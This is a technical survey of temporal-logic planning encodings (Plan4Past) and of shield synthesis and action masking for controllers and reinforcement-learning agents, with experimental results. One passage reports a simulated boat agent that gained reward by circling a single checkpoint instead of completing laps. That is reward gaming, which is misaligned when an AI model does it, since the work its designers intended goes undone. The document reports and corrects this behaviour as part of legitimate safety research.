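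In classical planning, the theorem implies that a sequence of actions solves the original problem exactly when it solves the encoded one. The same actions are available at every step, because the encoding changes no preconditions, and in the last state either both goals hold or neither does. The plan contains no bookkeeping actions to remove.

For FOND planning, the proof has to cover strategies. De Giacomo and colleagues turn a strategy for the original problem into one for the encoded problem by letting it ignore the new fluents. In the other direction, they compute the new fluents from the observed states and pass both to the strategy for the encoded problem. An execution of one strategy ends exactly when the matching execution of the other does. The new fluents update deterministically, so the encoding adds no branches. Strong solutions therefore correspond to strong solutions, and strong-cyclic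 solutions to strong-cyclic ones.

Planners for ordinary FOND problems usually return a policy, a table that assigns an action to each state regardless of history. Such a policy is insufficient in the original domain, where the right action in ∅ depends on whether a test has already passed. The encoded domain adds fluents that record only the history needed to evaluate the formula. ∅ before a successful test and ∅ after it are therefore different states, because "Y(O pass)" is false in the first and true in the second.

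### Reading the past and guessing the future

Like the bits of a monitor, the *k* new fluents of a formula act as a deterministic automaton with at most 2ᵏ modes, one for each combination of their values. The planner generates only the combinations it reaches during the search, so it never has to build the full automaton.

A deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula can have a number of modes that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The translation first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have exponentially many modes. The deterministic automaton must then track every set of modes the nondeterministic one could be in, and the number of such sets is exponential in the number of modes. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that progression, too, may have to produce a doubly exponential number of different formulas.

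The difference shows in the worst-case complexity of planning, measured in the size of the goal formula:

| Kind of planning | PPLTL goals | LTLf goals |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| FOND, strong or strong-cyclic | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size *n*. EXPTIME allows a running time of 2^p(*n*) for a polynomial p, and 2EXPTIME allows 2^(2^p(*n*)). A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. FOND planning is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain for both kinds of goal, as it is without temporal formulas.

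Neither logic has an advantage in classical planning, because a nondeterministic automaton is enough there. The planner chooses every action and knows the result, so it can also choose the automaton's moves and correct a bad choice by searching again. In FOND planning, the environment determines the outcome after the planner has made its choices. Suppose the operator may run only one test, and should fill the tank if it passes and leave the valve closed if it fails. In future form, the valve rule is "a test passes, and the valve is closed until then, or else the valve stays closed to the end". The operator's strategy satisfies this rule whether the test passes or fails, but a planner that must choose one side of the rule in the initial state will be wrong for one of the two outcomes. If it chooses the first side, the test may fail, and if it chooses the second, the test may pass and the tank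 must still stay empty.

The past form, open → O pass, requires no guessing, because the test's outcome affects the formula's value only after the light has shown it.

This advantage holds for formulas of equal length, but a rule that is short in future form may need a much longer past formula. Software with a bad worst-case bound is also not always slow. De Giacomo and colleagues remark that the best programs for turning LTLf formulas into deterministic automata often perform well, although they rely on a method whose theoretical bound is far worse than doubly exponential.

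### Plan4Past in classical planning

The group implemented the encoding in a tool called Plan4Past. In the 2022 tests, they first measured the encoding's overhead by replacing an ordinary goal g from competition problems with O g, which a plan can satisfy in the same way, and comparing running times. The planner Fast Downward took about as long with O g as with g on 102 block-stacking and 150 elevator-scheduling problems. The overhead was also small for MyND, a FOND planner, on 30 non-deterministic block-stacking problems and 40 problems about driving with a risk of flat tyres. With longer temporal goals in the tyre domain, every approach solved only a few problems.

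At that time, Baier and McIlraith's and Torres and Baier's compilers were not publicly available. The comparison followed in the 2023 paper of De Giacomo and colleagues, with Bonassi as its first author. All three compilers passed their output to the planner LAMA, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes per problem. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Domain (problems) | Plan4Past | Baier and McIlraith | Torres and Baier |
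|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers (47) | 40 | 28 | 13 |
| Blocksworld (36) | 36 | 9 | 16 |
| Openstacks (40) | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Elevator (29) | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| Total (152) | 122 | 80 | 48 |

Torres and Baier's compilation solved all 32 problems from their own tests. Plan4Past also solved them all and was roughly ten times faster. Bookkeeping made up 94.3% of the actions in the plans from Torres and Baier's compilation. In Blocksworld, for instance, its plans averaged 132.9 actions, of which 7.9 belonged to the original domain, while Plan4Past's plans averaged 7.5 actions. Without the bookkeeping actions, all three compilations give plans of similar length.

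The other 120 problems are larger, and the group designed them to strain the compilers. One Blocksworld plan has 652 actions, whereas the hardest Blocksworld problem from the older set needs 22. Baier and McIlraith's compiler finished only 7 of the 21 new Blocksworld problems, and LAMA solved one of those. Plan4Past solved all 21. Across all domains, Plan4Past compiled 94.7% of the problems within ten seconds. The two approaches perform alike where the automaton stays manageable. Both solved all 29 elevator problems, averaging 232 seconds for Plan4Past and 228 for Baier and McIlraith's compilation, and LAMA explored almost the same number of states for each. On the new Openstacks problems, which concern the order of production in a factory, Baier and McIlraith's compilation solved 8 and Plan4Past 7.

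The choice of goals somewhat favours the past-time encoding. The group wrote the new goals in PPLTL and then translated them into LTLf. For the older set, they translated LTLf formulas into PPLTL, but left out one family with nested *until* operators because they found no easy translation. However, they verified that both versions of every formula have the same minimal deterministic automaton, so the compilers worked on equivalent goals.

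### Plan4Past in FOND planning

Later in 2023, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals*, tested Plan4Past on problems with uncertain outcomes. They needed two versions of the encoding because FOND planners support fewer features of PDDL than classical planners do. One of the two planners they used, PRP, does not support axioms, so they wrote the split formulas directly into the conditions of the conditional effects and into the goal. This version can grow with the square of the length of the goal formula, whereas the version with axioms grows linearly. The other planner, Paladinus, supports axioms but not "or" in the conditions of effects, so they gave it the version with axioms.

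Even so, PRP had trouble preprocessing most of the compiled problems. Bonassi and colleagues therefore moved all the new effects into a separate action called `check`, which the planner must execute before every action of the original domain. The encoding they proved correct adds no actions, but the version they ran with PRP adds one `check` per step, which the reported policy sizes leave out.

The competitor was LTLFOND2FOND, a 2017 compiler by Alberto Camacho and others that builds an automaton for an LTLf goal. It also ran with PRP. The 333 problems came from three domains: stacking blocks, exploring a planet with rovers, and delivering coffee to offices with a robot. Plan4Past with PRP solved 252 of them, LTLFOND2FOND 166, and Plan4Past with Paladinus 159. All three solved the 43 older problems within seconds. They solved 209, 123 and 116 of the 290 new ones, respectively. The policies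 for the original actions were similar in size.

The two versions of Plan4Past ran with different planners, so their results do not show which version is better. Bonassi and colleagues attribute much of the gap in speed to Paladinus, which was slower than PRP on many of the problems. The comparison between Plan4Past and LTLFOND2FOND is more informative because both ran with PRP. LTLFOND2FOND solved more problems in the first 29.7 seconds, because PRP often took far longer to preprocess Plan4Past's complicated conditions than Plan4Past had taken to produce them. After that, Plan4Past was ahead.

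The form of the goal also affects which method performs better. One family of rover problems requires that at least one of several tasks be completed, wrapped in redundant *eventually* operators. Its automaton is tiny, and LTLFOND2FOND solved all 40 problems, while Plan4Past with PRP solved 37. On the problems used for comparison, they took an average of 2.8 and 27.4 seconds respectively. Plan4Past works on the formula as written and cannot reduce it to a simpler equivalent. When the goal was to complete all the tasks, the automaton became very large, and LTLFOND2FOND solved 10 of 40 problems, while Plan4Past with PRP solved 24.

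Most of the new goals require something to happen eventually, but one family in the coffee domain adds a prohibition. The robot must deliver coffee to every office, but it may not be in a certain office one step after being in a certain other one. Without the prohibition, Plan4Past with PRP solved 12 of 15 problems, Plan4Past with Paladinus 5, and LTLFOND2FOND 4. With it, they solved 2, 0 and 1. The prohibition makes the formula longer, which may account for part of the drop. In Plan4Past, it is also part of the goal, so the planner can keep searching from states where the robot has already broken the rule.

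## Shields for controllers and learning agents since 2015

Plan4Past gives a planner a rule before the planner chooses any actions, but this isn't possible for many systems. A traffic-light controller may arrive as a finished chip, and a program that learns by trial and error changes its behaviour while it runs. A shield for such a system has to act from outside, as Schneider's monitors do, but often cannot halt the system. It also has to step in before the system reaches a point where every remaining action breaks the rule. Shield synthesis computes such a shield in advance by treating the system and its environment as opponents in a game.

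### Correcting a traffic light

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) developed the method for hardware. At every tick of its clock, a hardware controller reads inputs and sets outputs. The shield reads both and can replace the outputs within the same tick. Unlike an edit automaton, it cannot hold outputs back until it knows more, because the hardware needs outputs at every tick. A traffic light, for example, must always show a signal.

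Their example is a junction between a highway and a farm road. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and even the weather, which can make it too complex to verify. The shield enforces only three rules:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red while an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- Green never passes directly from one road to the other, so both lights must be red in between.

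A shield that kept both lights red forever would enforce all three. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning the shield changes the controller's output only if a violation would otherwise become unavoidable, and then as little as possible.

Suppose the farm road has green and the controller turns the highway green as well. The shield can keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. Both corrections obey the rules, but the shield has no information about which one a correct controller would have chosen. This matters at the next tick, because giving green to the highway alone is legal after a double red but illegal after green for the farm road. The shield of Bloem and colleagues therefore tracks every state that a legal output could have led to, and counts a second violation only if the next output is illegal from all of them.

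A *k-stabilising* shield deviates from the controller for at most *k* consecutive ticks after a violation. If the controller breaks a rule again during this recovery, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer limits how far it deviates from the controller. The synthesis tool starts with *k* = 1 and raises *k* if no such shield exists. For the traffic lights, it found a shield with *k* = 1 in a fraction of a second. That shield has to replace the double green with a double red, because it can follow every legal next output only from a double red.

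Bloem and colleagues also built a rare bug into a controller to test the shield. If the last car left the farm road at a particular moment, the controller switched straight from green on the farm road to green on the highway. A shield with *k* = 1 turns the first tick of highway green into red for both roads, then lets the controller continue. The finished circuit needed 41 logic gates and five memory cells. Synthesis time does not depend on the size of the controller, but in the worst case it is exponential in the number of states of the automaton for the rules, because the shield tracks sets of those states.

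### From a safety formula to a set of allowed actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. A penalty for breaking a rule therefore teaches it only after the damage has occurred. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shield synthesis to this setting in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

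One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent should learn to keep the water warm using little energy. It has no model of how energy use depends on the water level, and the shield does not require one.

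The construction has five steps:

1. Translate the safety formula into a deterministic automaton with an error state. For the tank, this automaton records how long the valve has kept its current setting.
2. Describe the environment by a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which covers everything that can happen but contains no probabilities. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre.
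3. Combine the two automata into a *safety game*, whose states are pairs of automaton states. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the first automaton reaches its error state. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the agent wins, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct.
4. Compute the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
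5. In each state and for each observation, allow exactly those actions that lead to another state in the winning region.

The fourth step works backwards from the error state. A state is lost if the environment can produce an observation after which every action leads to a lost state. The computation repeats this test until it finds no more lost states. In the tank, a level of 98 litres is lost if the valve must stay open for one more second, because 2 more litres would fill the tank. A level of 96 litres is therefore lost if the valve must stay open for two more seconds, so the agent may not open the valve at 94 litres. It may open the valve at 93 litres, since the level can then reach at most 99 before the valve can close. Similarly, the agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

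A monitor for the same formula would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, since doing so breaks no rule at that moment. Two seconds later, the agent would have to either let the tank overflow or change the valve too soon. Solving the safety game reveals this problem in advance. The tank's game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second.

They prove that the shield always leaves at least one action, because every state in the winning region has, for every observation, an action that stays in the region. They also prove that it never blocks an action needlessly. For each blocked action, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, taking the action would lead to a violation with non-zero probability no matter what the agent did afterwards. Both proofs depend on the abstraction. For example, if the inlet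 could really deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank.

### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is not allowed. This second kind also works with an agent that has finished learning and does not know about the shield. During learning, however, the reward may be for an action the agent did not choose. If the agent chose to open the valve and the shield kept it closed, the environment's reward is for keeping it closed.

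Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to learn from a step in which the shield replaced its action. The agent can record a penalty for the action it chose, or it can credit that action with the reward that followed. With the second method, the agent may learn to prefer forbidden actions, but this does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing them. The researchers also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first allowed one. In one of their grid-world tests, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

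Learning methods that are guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy keep this guarantee under either type of shield, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the same kind. To keep the guarantee, the agent generally has to observe the shield's state as well. A post-posed shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, since otherwise the environment would appear to change while the agent was learning.

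In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. A neural network chose among eight headings, and the car moved 3 pixels per step and turned by at most 7.5 degrees. It earned a reward for clockwise movement and a penalty for driving the other way or hitting a wall. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and synthesis took two seconds. Without the shield, the car improved but was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield and no penalties for replaced actions, it learned faster and never crashed. Shields do not always speed up learning, however. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations but made no difference to the agent's performance.

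### Pure-Past Action Masking

The games in these experiments were small. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), object that the size of the automaton for a future-time safety formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Solving the game takes time linear in the size of the combined automaton, so most of the computational burden comes from translating the formula into an automaton. The agent also has to learn in a state space that includes all the automaton's states.

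Varricchione and colleagues attach a PPLTL formula to each action, and the agent may take the action only if the formula is true of the history. Evaluating the formula requires remembering only the values of its subformulas at the previous step, as in Havelund and Roşu's monitor. These values are stored as true-or-false features in the agent's state. The number of features is linear in the length of the formulas, so the state space grows by at most a single exponential. The researchers prove that the agent can still learn a policy that is optimal among those the formulas permit.

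For the water tank, they give these conditions:

- open: level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → Y closed ∧ YY closed)
- close: level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → Y open ∧ YY open)

The numbers 93 and 4 are the limits that the safety game computed. Here the designer has to work them out by hand, and nothing checks the result. Varricchione and colleagues assume that the agent always has at least one permitted action, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues prove it. The difference matters even in this small example. Suppose that the agent has to set the valve to open or closed every second, as in the original tank. It opens the valve at 93 litres, and a second later the level is 95. The first condition now forbids "open" because the level is above 93, and the second forbids "close" because the valve has been open for only one second. The agent has no action left. To repair the first condition, one can apply the limit of 93 only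 when the valve is closed and add a limit of 97 for keeping it open:

level ≤ 97 ∧ (closed → (level ≤ 93 ∧ Y closed ∧ YY closed)).

The condition for closing needs a similar change. The 2024 planning encodings also avoid the safety game, but in them the planner searches for a strategy that covers every outcome.

Varricchione and colleagues also prove that masks can express every restriction that a shield can, provided the formulas can refer to the abstraction's state, the observations and the agent's actions. They prove this by describing a finished shield's allowed actions in PPLTL. Suitable formulas therefore exist, but finding them this way requires solving the game first.

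In the first experiment by Varricchione and colleagues, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party with four guests. It may not serve alcohol to children or give anyone a second drink or snack. The robot cannot tell children from adults and does not remember whom it has served, but the mask has access to this information. They compared the mask with a *restraining bolt*, which gives the agent extra reward for obeying the rules but does not enforce them. Over ten runs, the masked agent learned all four serving tasks sooner and collected a higher median reward. The agent with the restraining bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times.

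In the second experiment, a boat is meant to sail clockwise around a track and earns a reward whenever it reaches one of four checkpoints from the correct side. An ordinary learner collected this reward by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint and made no net progress. The mask allowed the boat to move west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one, a condition expressed by the *since* formula ¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east). With this and similar conditions for the other directions, the boat learned to complete laps and reached the best possible score. Neither experiment includes a synthesised shield for comparison, so they show that good preconditions help but do not measure how much time the method saves.

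### Keeping the goal reachable

A shield from a safety game guarantees that the agent can obey the rule forever, but the agent may still become unable to reach the goal. Such a shield would not prevent the dead end in the valve plant, where the operator uses up the only test and closes the valve before filling the tank.

*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) presents shields that also prevent this kind of mistake. The agents run on a limited resource, such as battery charge, that they can refill only at certain places. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model with uncertain outcomes in which the agent cannot see the full state. The agent tracks which states it might be in, called its *belief support*, and always knows its resource level. A combination of belief support and resource level is a *trap* if no policy from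 there both avoids running out and reaches the goal with probability 1.

Ajdarów and colleagues call a shield *exact* if it meets three conditions:

- No policy that obeys the shield ever runs out of the resource.
- No policy that obeys it ever enters a trap.
- Every policy that never runs out and reaches the goal with probability 1 obeys the shield.

Such a shield is a table that gives, for each belief support and action, the lowest resource level at which the agent may take the action. To compute the table, the algorithm must rule out any charging station where the agent can refill forever but can never safely leave for the goal. It stops treating these stations as places to recharge, recomputes the required resource levels, and repeats until it finds no more of them. The running time is exponential in the number of states, because a belief support can be any set of states.

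An exact shield keeps the goal reachable but does not make the agent go there. An agent could still travel between two good charging stations forever. Ajdarów and colleagues therefore combined the shield with POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. For comparison they ran POMCP without a shield and treated an empty battery as a breakdown from which the agent could never reach the goal. These are the percentages over 100 runs in two of their domains:

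| Task | Never ran out, with shield | Never ran out, without | Reached goal, with shield | Reached goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 100 | 61 | 98 | 60 |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 100 | 6 | 87 | 5 |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 100 | 99 | 50 | 56 |

In the underwater tasks, the unshielded planner usually failed because it ran out of power, so the shield improved both safety and progress. In Manhattan, the unshielded car reached the goal slightly more often, in 56 per cent of runs compared with 50 per cent for the shielded car. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the shield blocks a fast way to the goal that carries a small risk of an empty battery. This is plausible, but with 100 runs each, the difference could also be chance. The shielded car's failure to reach the goal in half of its runs does not contradict the theory, since each run had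 a time limit and the shield guarantees only that the goal remains reachable.

The shield for the car in Manhattan took 65 seconds to compute for 22,434 states, while the one for the underwater vehicle on the 20 × 20 grid took 494 seconds for 400 states. The car's position is always known and only the traffic is uncertain, whereas the underwater vehicle's own position is uncertain. Uncertainty about position multiplies the possible belief supports and can add more computation time than a large map does.

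### Splitting large models

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the number of belief supports by dividing the model into parts, for example the four quadrants of a grid. They compute a shield for each part with the probabilistic model checker Storm, which also tracks the belief support while the agent runs. At run time, the agent may take only actions that all the partial shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent restricted in this way never enters a forbidden state.

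In a maze with traps and 401 states, synthesis of a single shield timed out, while the divided version took 1,605 seconds. In the smallest maze, with 37 states, dividing the model increased synthesis time from one second to two. In a task about intercepting a robot, the divided version handled 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest version for which single-shield synthesis finished. Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods did, but the gain in their table of synthesis times is more modest.

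The safety theorem does not guarantee that the partial shields have an allowed action in common. Suppose the agent might be in either of two quadrants, where only "left" is safe in one and only "right" is safe in the other. Each partial shield allows an action, but not the same one. A shield for the whole model would have kept the agent out of this situation.

### Rules that no shield can enforce

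Sometimes the initial state of the safety game is already lost, and then no shield exists. The synthesis tool can report this, but the designer also needs to know which part of the rule is at fault. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of events that defeats every possible shield. Their rules can contain numbers, as in this example with two integers, *x* set by the environment and *y* by the system:

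- If *x* < 2, then *y* must be greater than 1 in the next step.
- If *x* ≥ 2, then *y* must be less than *x* in the same step.

Each requirement can be met by itself. But if the environment sets *x* to 1 and then to 2, the second value of *y* must be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no such integer exists. The method finds this sequence by writing out the rule for *k* steps and using a logic solver such as Z3 to check whether there are values of *x* for which all values of *y* break it. For *k* = 1 no such values exist, and for *k* = 2 the solver returns 1 and 2.

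Rodríguez and colleagues call this an *unconditional* explanation because the environment's moves do not depend on the system's. Some rules can be defeated only by an environment that reacts to the system. For these, the method searches for *conditional* explanations, in which each move may depend on the system's earlier moves. Either kind of explanation proves that no shield exists. For every safety rule that no shield can enforce, the conditional search finds an explanation if *k* is large enough. If a shield exists, the search finds nothing at any length. A search that fails up to some limit does not rule out a longer explanation.

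### Limiting the probability of a violation

A safety game does not distinguish unlikely events from likely ones, so an inlet valve that occasionally sticks open can make every action in the water tank count as unsafe. A designer may then prefer to limit the probability of a violation. Varricchione and colleagues describe a 2017 method of this kind by Mason and others. It finds policies that satisfy probabilistic constraints in a simplified model, then uses them to restrict the agent's actions in the full model. If the simplified model is accurate, every policy the method returns satisfies the constraints, but the method may fail to find one even where one exists.

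A limit on the risk of each single step does not limit the total risk. If an agent may accept a 1 per cent chance of a violation at every step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total below a stated level, the shield can carry a risk budget *b* from step to step. Let *m*(*s*) be the lowest probability of ever breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from state *s*. If an action leads to each possible next state *s′* with probability *p*(*s′*), the shield allows it only if it can give every *s′* a new budget *b*(*s′*) such that

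*b*(*s′*) ≥ *m*(*s′*) for every *s′*, and Σ *p*(*s′*) · *b*(*s′*) ≤ *b*.

Suppose the budget is 5 per cent. An action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the agent can avoid all further risk, and with probability 0.1 to a state where the risk is at least 20 per cent. The action uses at least 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points of the budget, so the shield allows it. If the budget were 1 per cent, the shield would block the action. A state that breaks the rule has *m* = 1 and needs a budget of 100 per cent. Since the average budget never grows from one step to the next, the probability of reaching such a state cannot exceed the initial budget.

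The remaining budget depends on the risks the agent has already taken, so it must be part of the state, like the stored bits of a past-time monitor. The shield also needs the probabilities of outcomes, or safe upper bounds on the risks, whereas the abstraction in a safety game only has to list the possible outcomes.

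## Three ways to compile a shield into a planning problem, 2024

A FOND domain, like the abstraction in a safety game, lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. The abstraction needs only the facts relevant to safety, but the domain must also describe the facts that the goal depends on, so that a planner can look for a strategy that obeys a rule and reaches the goal. Bonassi and colleagues defined this task in 2024 as *Shielded FOND planning* and gave three ways to compile it into ordinary FOND planning. All three build on the 2023 FOND version of the past-time encoding, and each compiled problem has a solution exactly when the shielded problem has one. They differ in how far a planner can search beyond a violation of the shield, and in how much they add to the problem to prevent this.

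### The problem and its solutions

A Shielded FOND problem is a triple ⟨D, G, φ⟩:

- D is a FOND domain with its fluents, axioms, actions and initial state.
- G is the goal, a condition on the final state alone.
- φ is the shield, a PPLTL formula.

A strategy is a *shield-compliant* solution if it meets two conditions:

1. Every trace that it can produce is finite and ends in a state that satisfies G. For a strong-cyclic solution, this applies only to the stochastically fair traces.
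2. φ is true of every prefix of every trace that it can produce.

Fairness, the assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed, matters only for the first condition. If a cracked seal keeps the valve test from ever passing, the strategy "repeat the test until it passes, then open the valve" never reaches its goal, but the valve stays closed. The agent is therefore safe even without fairness, as long as the domain D lists every outcome. If the test could also burst the valve open and D left this out, a strategy computed from D could break the rule.

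The prefixes of a trace include its first state, so a problem has no solution if its initial state breaks the shield. They also include the whole trace, so the final state must satisfy both G and φ. Since a trace consists of states, the shield can refer to fluents but not directly to actions. To forbid two tests in a row, for example, the designer has to add a fluent that is true whenever the last action was a test. Bonassi and colleagues leave direct references to actions for future work.

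Two earlier compilers each cover part of this task. TCORE stops the planner from taking forbidden actions, but it accepts only PDDL3 constraints and actions with a single outcome. Plan4Past accepts any past formula and actions with uncertain outcomes, but it makes the formula part of the goal, so the planner can keep searching after a violation.

### An invented valve problem

An invented example, smaller than the valve plant and without a tank, is enough to show all three compilations at work. It has two fluents, `passed` and `open`, both false at first, and two actions:

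| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Test | none | `passed` becomes true, or `passed` becomes false |
| Open | none | `open` becomes true, `passed` becomes false |

The goal is `open`, and the shield is ¬open ∨ O passed, which means that the valve is closed or a test has passed at some point. A single Open action would be a strong solution without the shield, but the shield requires the agent to test until a test passes and then open the valve. This solution is strong-cyclic, and no strong solution exists because every test might fail.

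The past-time encoding needs one new fluent for the shield, "Y(O passed)". It is true if a test had passed by the previous state, and the name `earlier` will do for it here. O passed is then true in a state if `passed` or `earlier` is true, so the shield has the same value as

¬open ∨ passed ∨ earlier.

Every outcome of every action also updates `earlier`, making it true if `passed` or `earlier` was true before the action and false otherwise.

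Three digits can describe an encoded state, with 1 for true and 0 for false, in the order `passed`, `open`, `earlier`. The initial state is 000. A failed test leaves the agent in 000, and a successful one leads to 100. Opening the valve from 100 leads to 011, where `passed` is false again but `earlier` is true, so the shield still holds. If the agent opens the valve without a test, it goes from 000 to 010, which breaks the shield.

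The solution is therefore the same for all three compilations, a table with two entries, Test in 000 and Open in 100. The agent can observe only `passed` and `open` in the plant, so it needs a controller that updates the extra fluents and looks up the next action, as Bonassi and colleagues described in their 2023 paper.

### The goal encoding

The simplest compilation makes the shield part of the goal. Bonassi and colleagues call it TEG, for "temporally extended goal". It replaces G by

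G ∧ H φ,

One of the three compilations combines the goal and the shield into a single formula, "the goal is true now, and the shield has been true in every state so far", and applies the past-time encoding to the whole formula. It serves as a baseline, since Plan4Past can already produce it.

H φ abbreviates ¬O¬φ, so the encoding adds one more fluent, "Y(O¬φ)". This fluent, `broken` for short, is true if the shield was false in some earlier state. In the valve problem, the encoded goal is

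open ∧ (¬open ∨ passed ∨ earlier) ∧ ¬broken.

The middle part checks the current state and `broken` covers all the earlier ones.

The actions keep their original preconditions, so the planner can apply Open in the initial state. It reaches 010 with `broken` still false, because `broken` lags one step behind. The shield formula is false there, so the goal is false too. Any further action makes `broken` true, and no action makes it false again. The planner can still test, and if the test passes, it reaches 110, where the shield formula is true again. From there it can reach 111 and 011. In 011 the valve is open and a test has passed, just as in a solved problem, and only the value of `broken` shows that this branch is useless.

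Every state that the planner reaches after a violation is a dead end. The goal encoding still gives the right answer, because no strategy that ends in such a state counts as a solution. But the actions don't stop the planner from searching past a violation, so it may explore many of these states.

### The detection encoding

The detection encoding, VDT or *Violation-Detection Technique* in the paper, stops the search as soon as a state breaks the shield. It applies the past-time encoding to φ alone, without H, and then makes two changes. Writing val(φ) for the fact that the axioms derive about φ in the current state, they are:

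- The precondition of every action *a* becomes Pre(*a*) ∧ val(φ).
- The goal becomes G ∧ val(φ).

In the valve problem, Test and Open both receive the precondition ¬open ∨ passed ∨ earlier. This condition is true in 000 because the valve is closed, so the planner can still apply Open there and reach 010. In 010 the condition is false, so the planner has no action left. The goal is also false there, so the planner drops the branch.

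The new precondition checks the state before an action, which is the result of the previous action, so every action needs it, including actions that could never break the shield themselves. Test cannot open the valve, but without the precondition the planner could test in 010 and then reach states where the shield formula is true again. Nothing would record the earlier violation, since this encoding has no `broken` fluent. It doesn't need one when every action has the precondition, because no action can then follow a violation.

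The last state of a trace needs a separate check because no action follows it. If the goal were still `open` alone, the planner would apply Open in the initial state, reach 010 and stop there with the goal satisfied. No precondition would test the shield in 010. This one-action plan would even count as a strong solution, because Open has only one outcome. Adding val(φ) to the goal prevents the planner from finishing in 010.

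The same two checks also handle a bad initial state. If the valve were open at the start and no test had passed, no action would be applicable and the goal would be false, so an ordinary planner would report that the problem has no solution.

### Regression through an action's effects

To reject Open before it leads to 010, a compiler has to work out whether the shield will hold after an action. It can do this by regression, as TCORE does. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, traces the idea to Edsger Dijkstra's 1976 work on programs and stresses that regression gives the least restrictive condition that guarantees the formula will hold after the action. This matters for a shield because any stricter condition would also block some safe actions.

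Consider one outcome of an action, made up of conditional effects. For a fluent *f*, let Γ(*f*) be the "or" of all the conditions under which the outcome makes *f* true, and Γ(¬*f*) the "or" of all those under which it makes *f* false. An effect that always takes place has the condition "true". If no effect makes *f* true, Γ(*f*) is "false", and likewise for Γ(¬*f*). Then *f* is true after the outcome exactly when

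Γ(*f*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ(¬*f*))

is true before it. In words, either the outcome makes *f* true, or *f* is true already and the outcome does not make it false. To regress a formula without temporal operators, one replaces each of its fluents by the corresponding condition.

For example, Open unconditionally makes `open` true and `passed` false. Regressing `open` gives true ∨ (open ∧ ¬false), which simplifies to true, and regressing `passed` gives false ∨ (passed ∧ ¬true), which simplifies to false. Conditional effects leave a formula to check. If an outcome makes *a* false whenever *c* is true, and no effect makes *a* true, then regressing *a* gives *a* ∧ ¬*c*.

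This construction comes from Rintanen's *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* (2008). Rintanen also requires that no fluent become both true and false in the same step, since he treats an action that would cause this as not executable. In the domains of Bonassi and colleagues, the positive effect takes precedence in such a conflict. The formula above already gives that result, because Γ(*f*) alone makes the formula true.

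Rintanen also covers actions with several outcomes. He regresses the formula through each outcome separately and joins the results with "and", so that the formula holds afterwards whichever outcome occurs. In one of his examples, an action either makes *b* true or makes *c* false, and *b* and *c* should have equal values afterwards. The first outcome requires *c* to be true already, and the second requires *b* to be false already. The condition is therefore *c* ∧ ¬*b*, together with the action's own precondition.

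### The regression encoding

A shield also contains *yesterday* and *since*, which need rules of their own. For each outcome of each action, the regression encoding, or RE, adds a second set of axioms next to those of the past-time encoding. The original axioms compute val(ψ), the value of a subformula ψ now. The new ones compute its value after the outcome, next(ψ) for short:

| Subformula | next is true if … |
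|---|---|
| fluent p | the regression of p through the outcome is true |
| Y ψ | val(ψ) is true |
| ψ₁ S ψ₂ | next(ψ₂) is true, or both next(ψ₁) and val(ψ₁ S ψ₂) are true |
| ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | next(ψ₁) and next(ψ₂) are both true |
| ¬ψ | next(ψ) is false |

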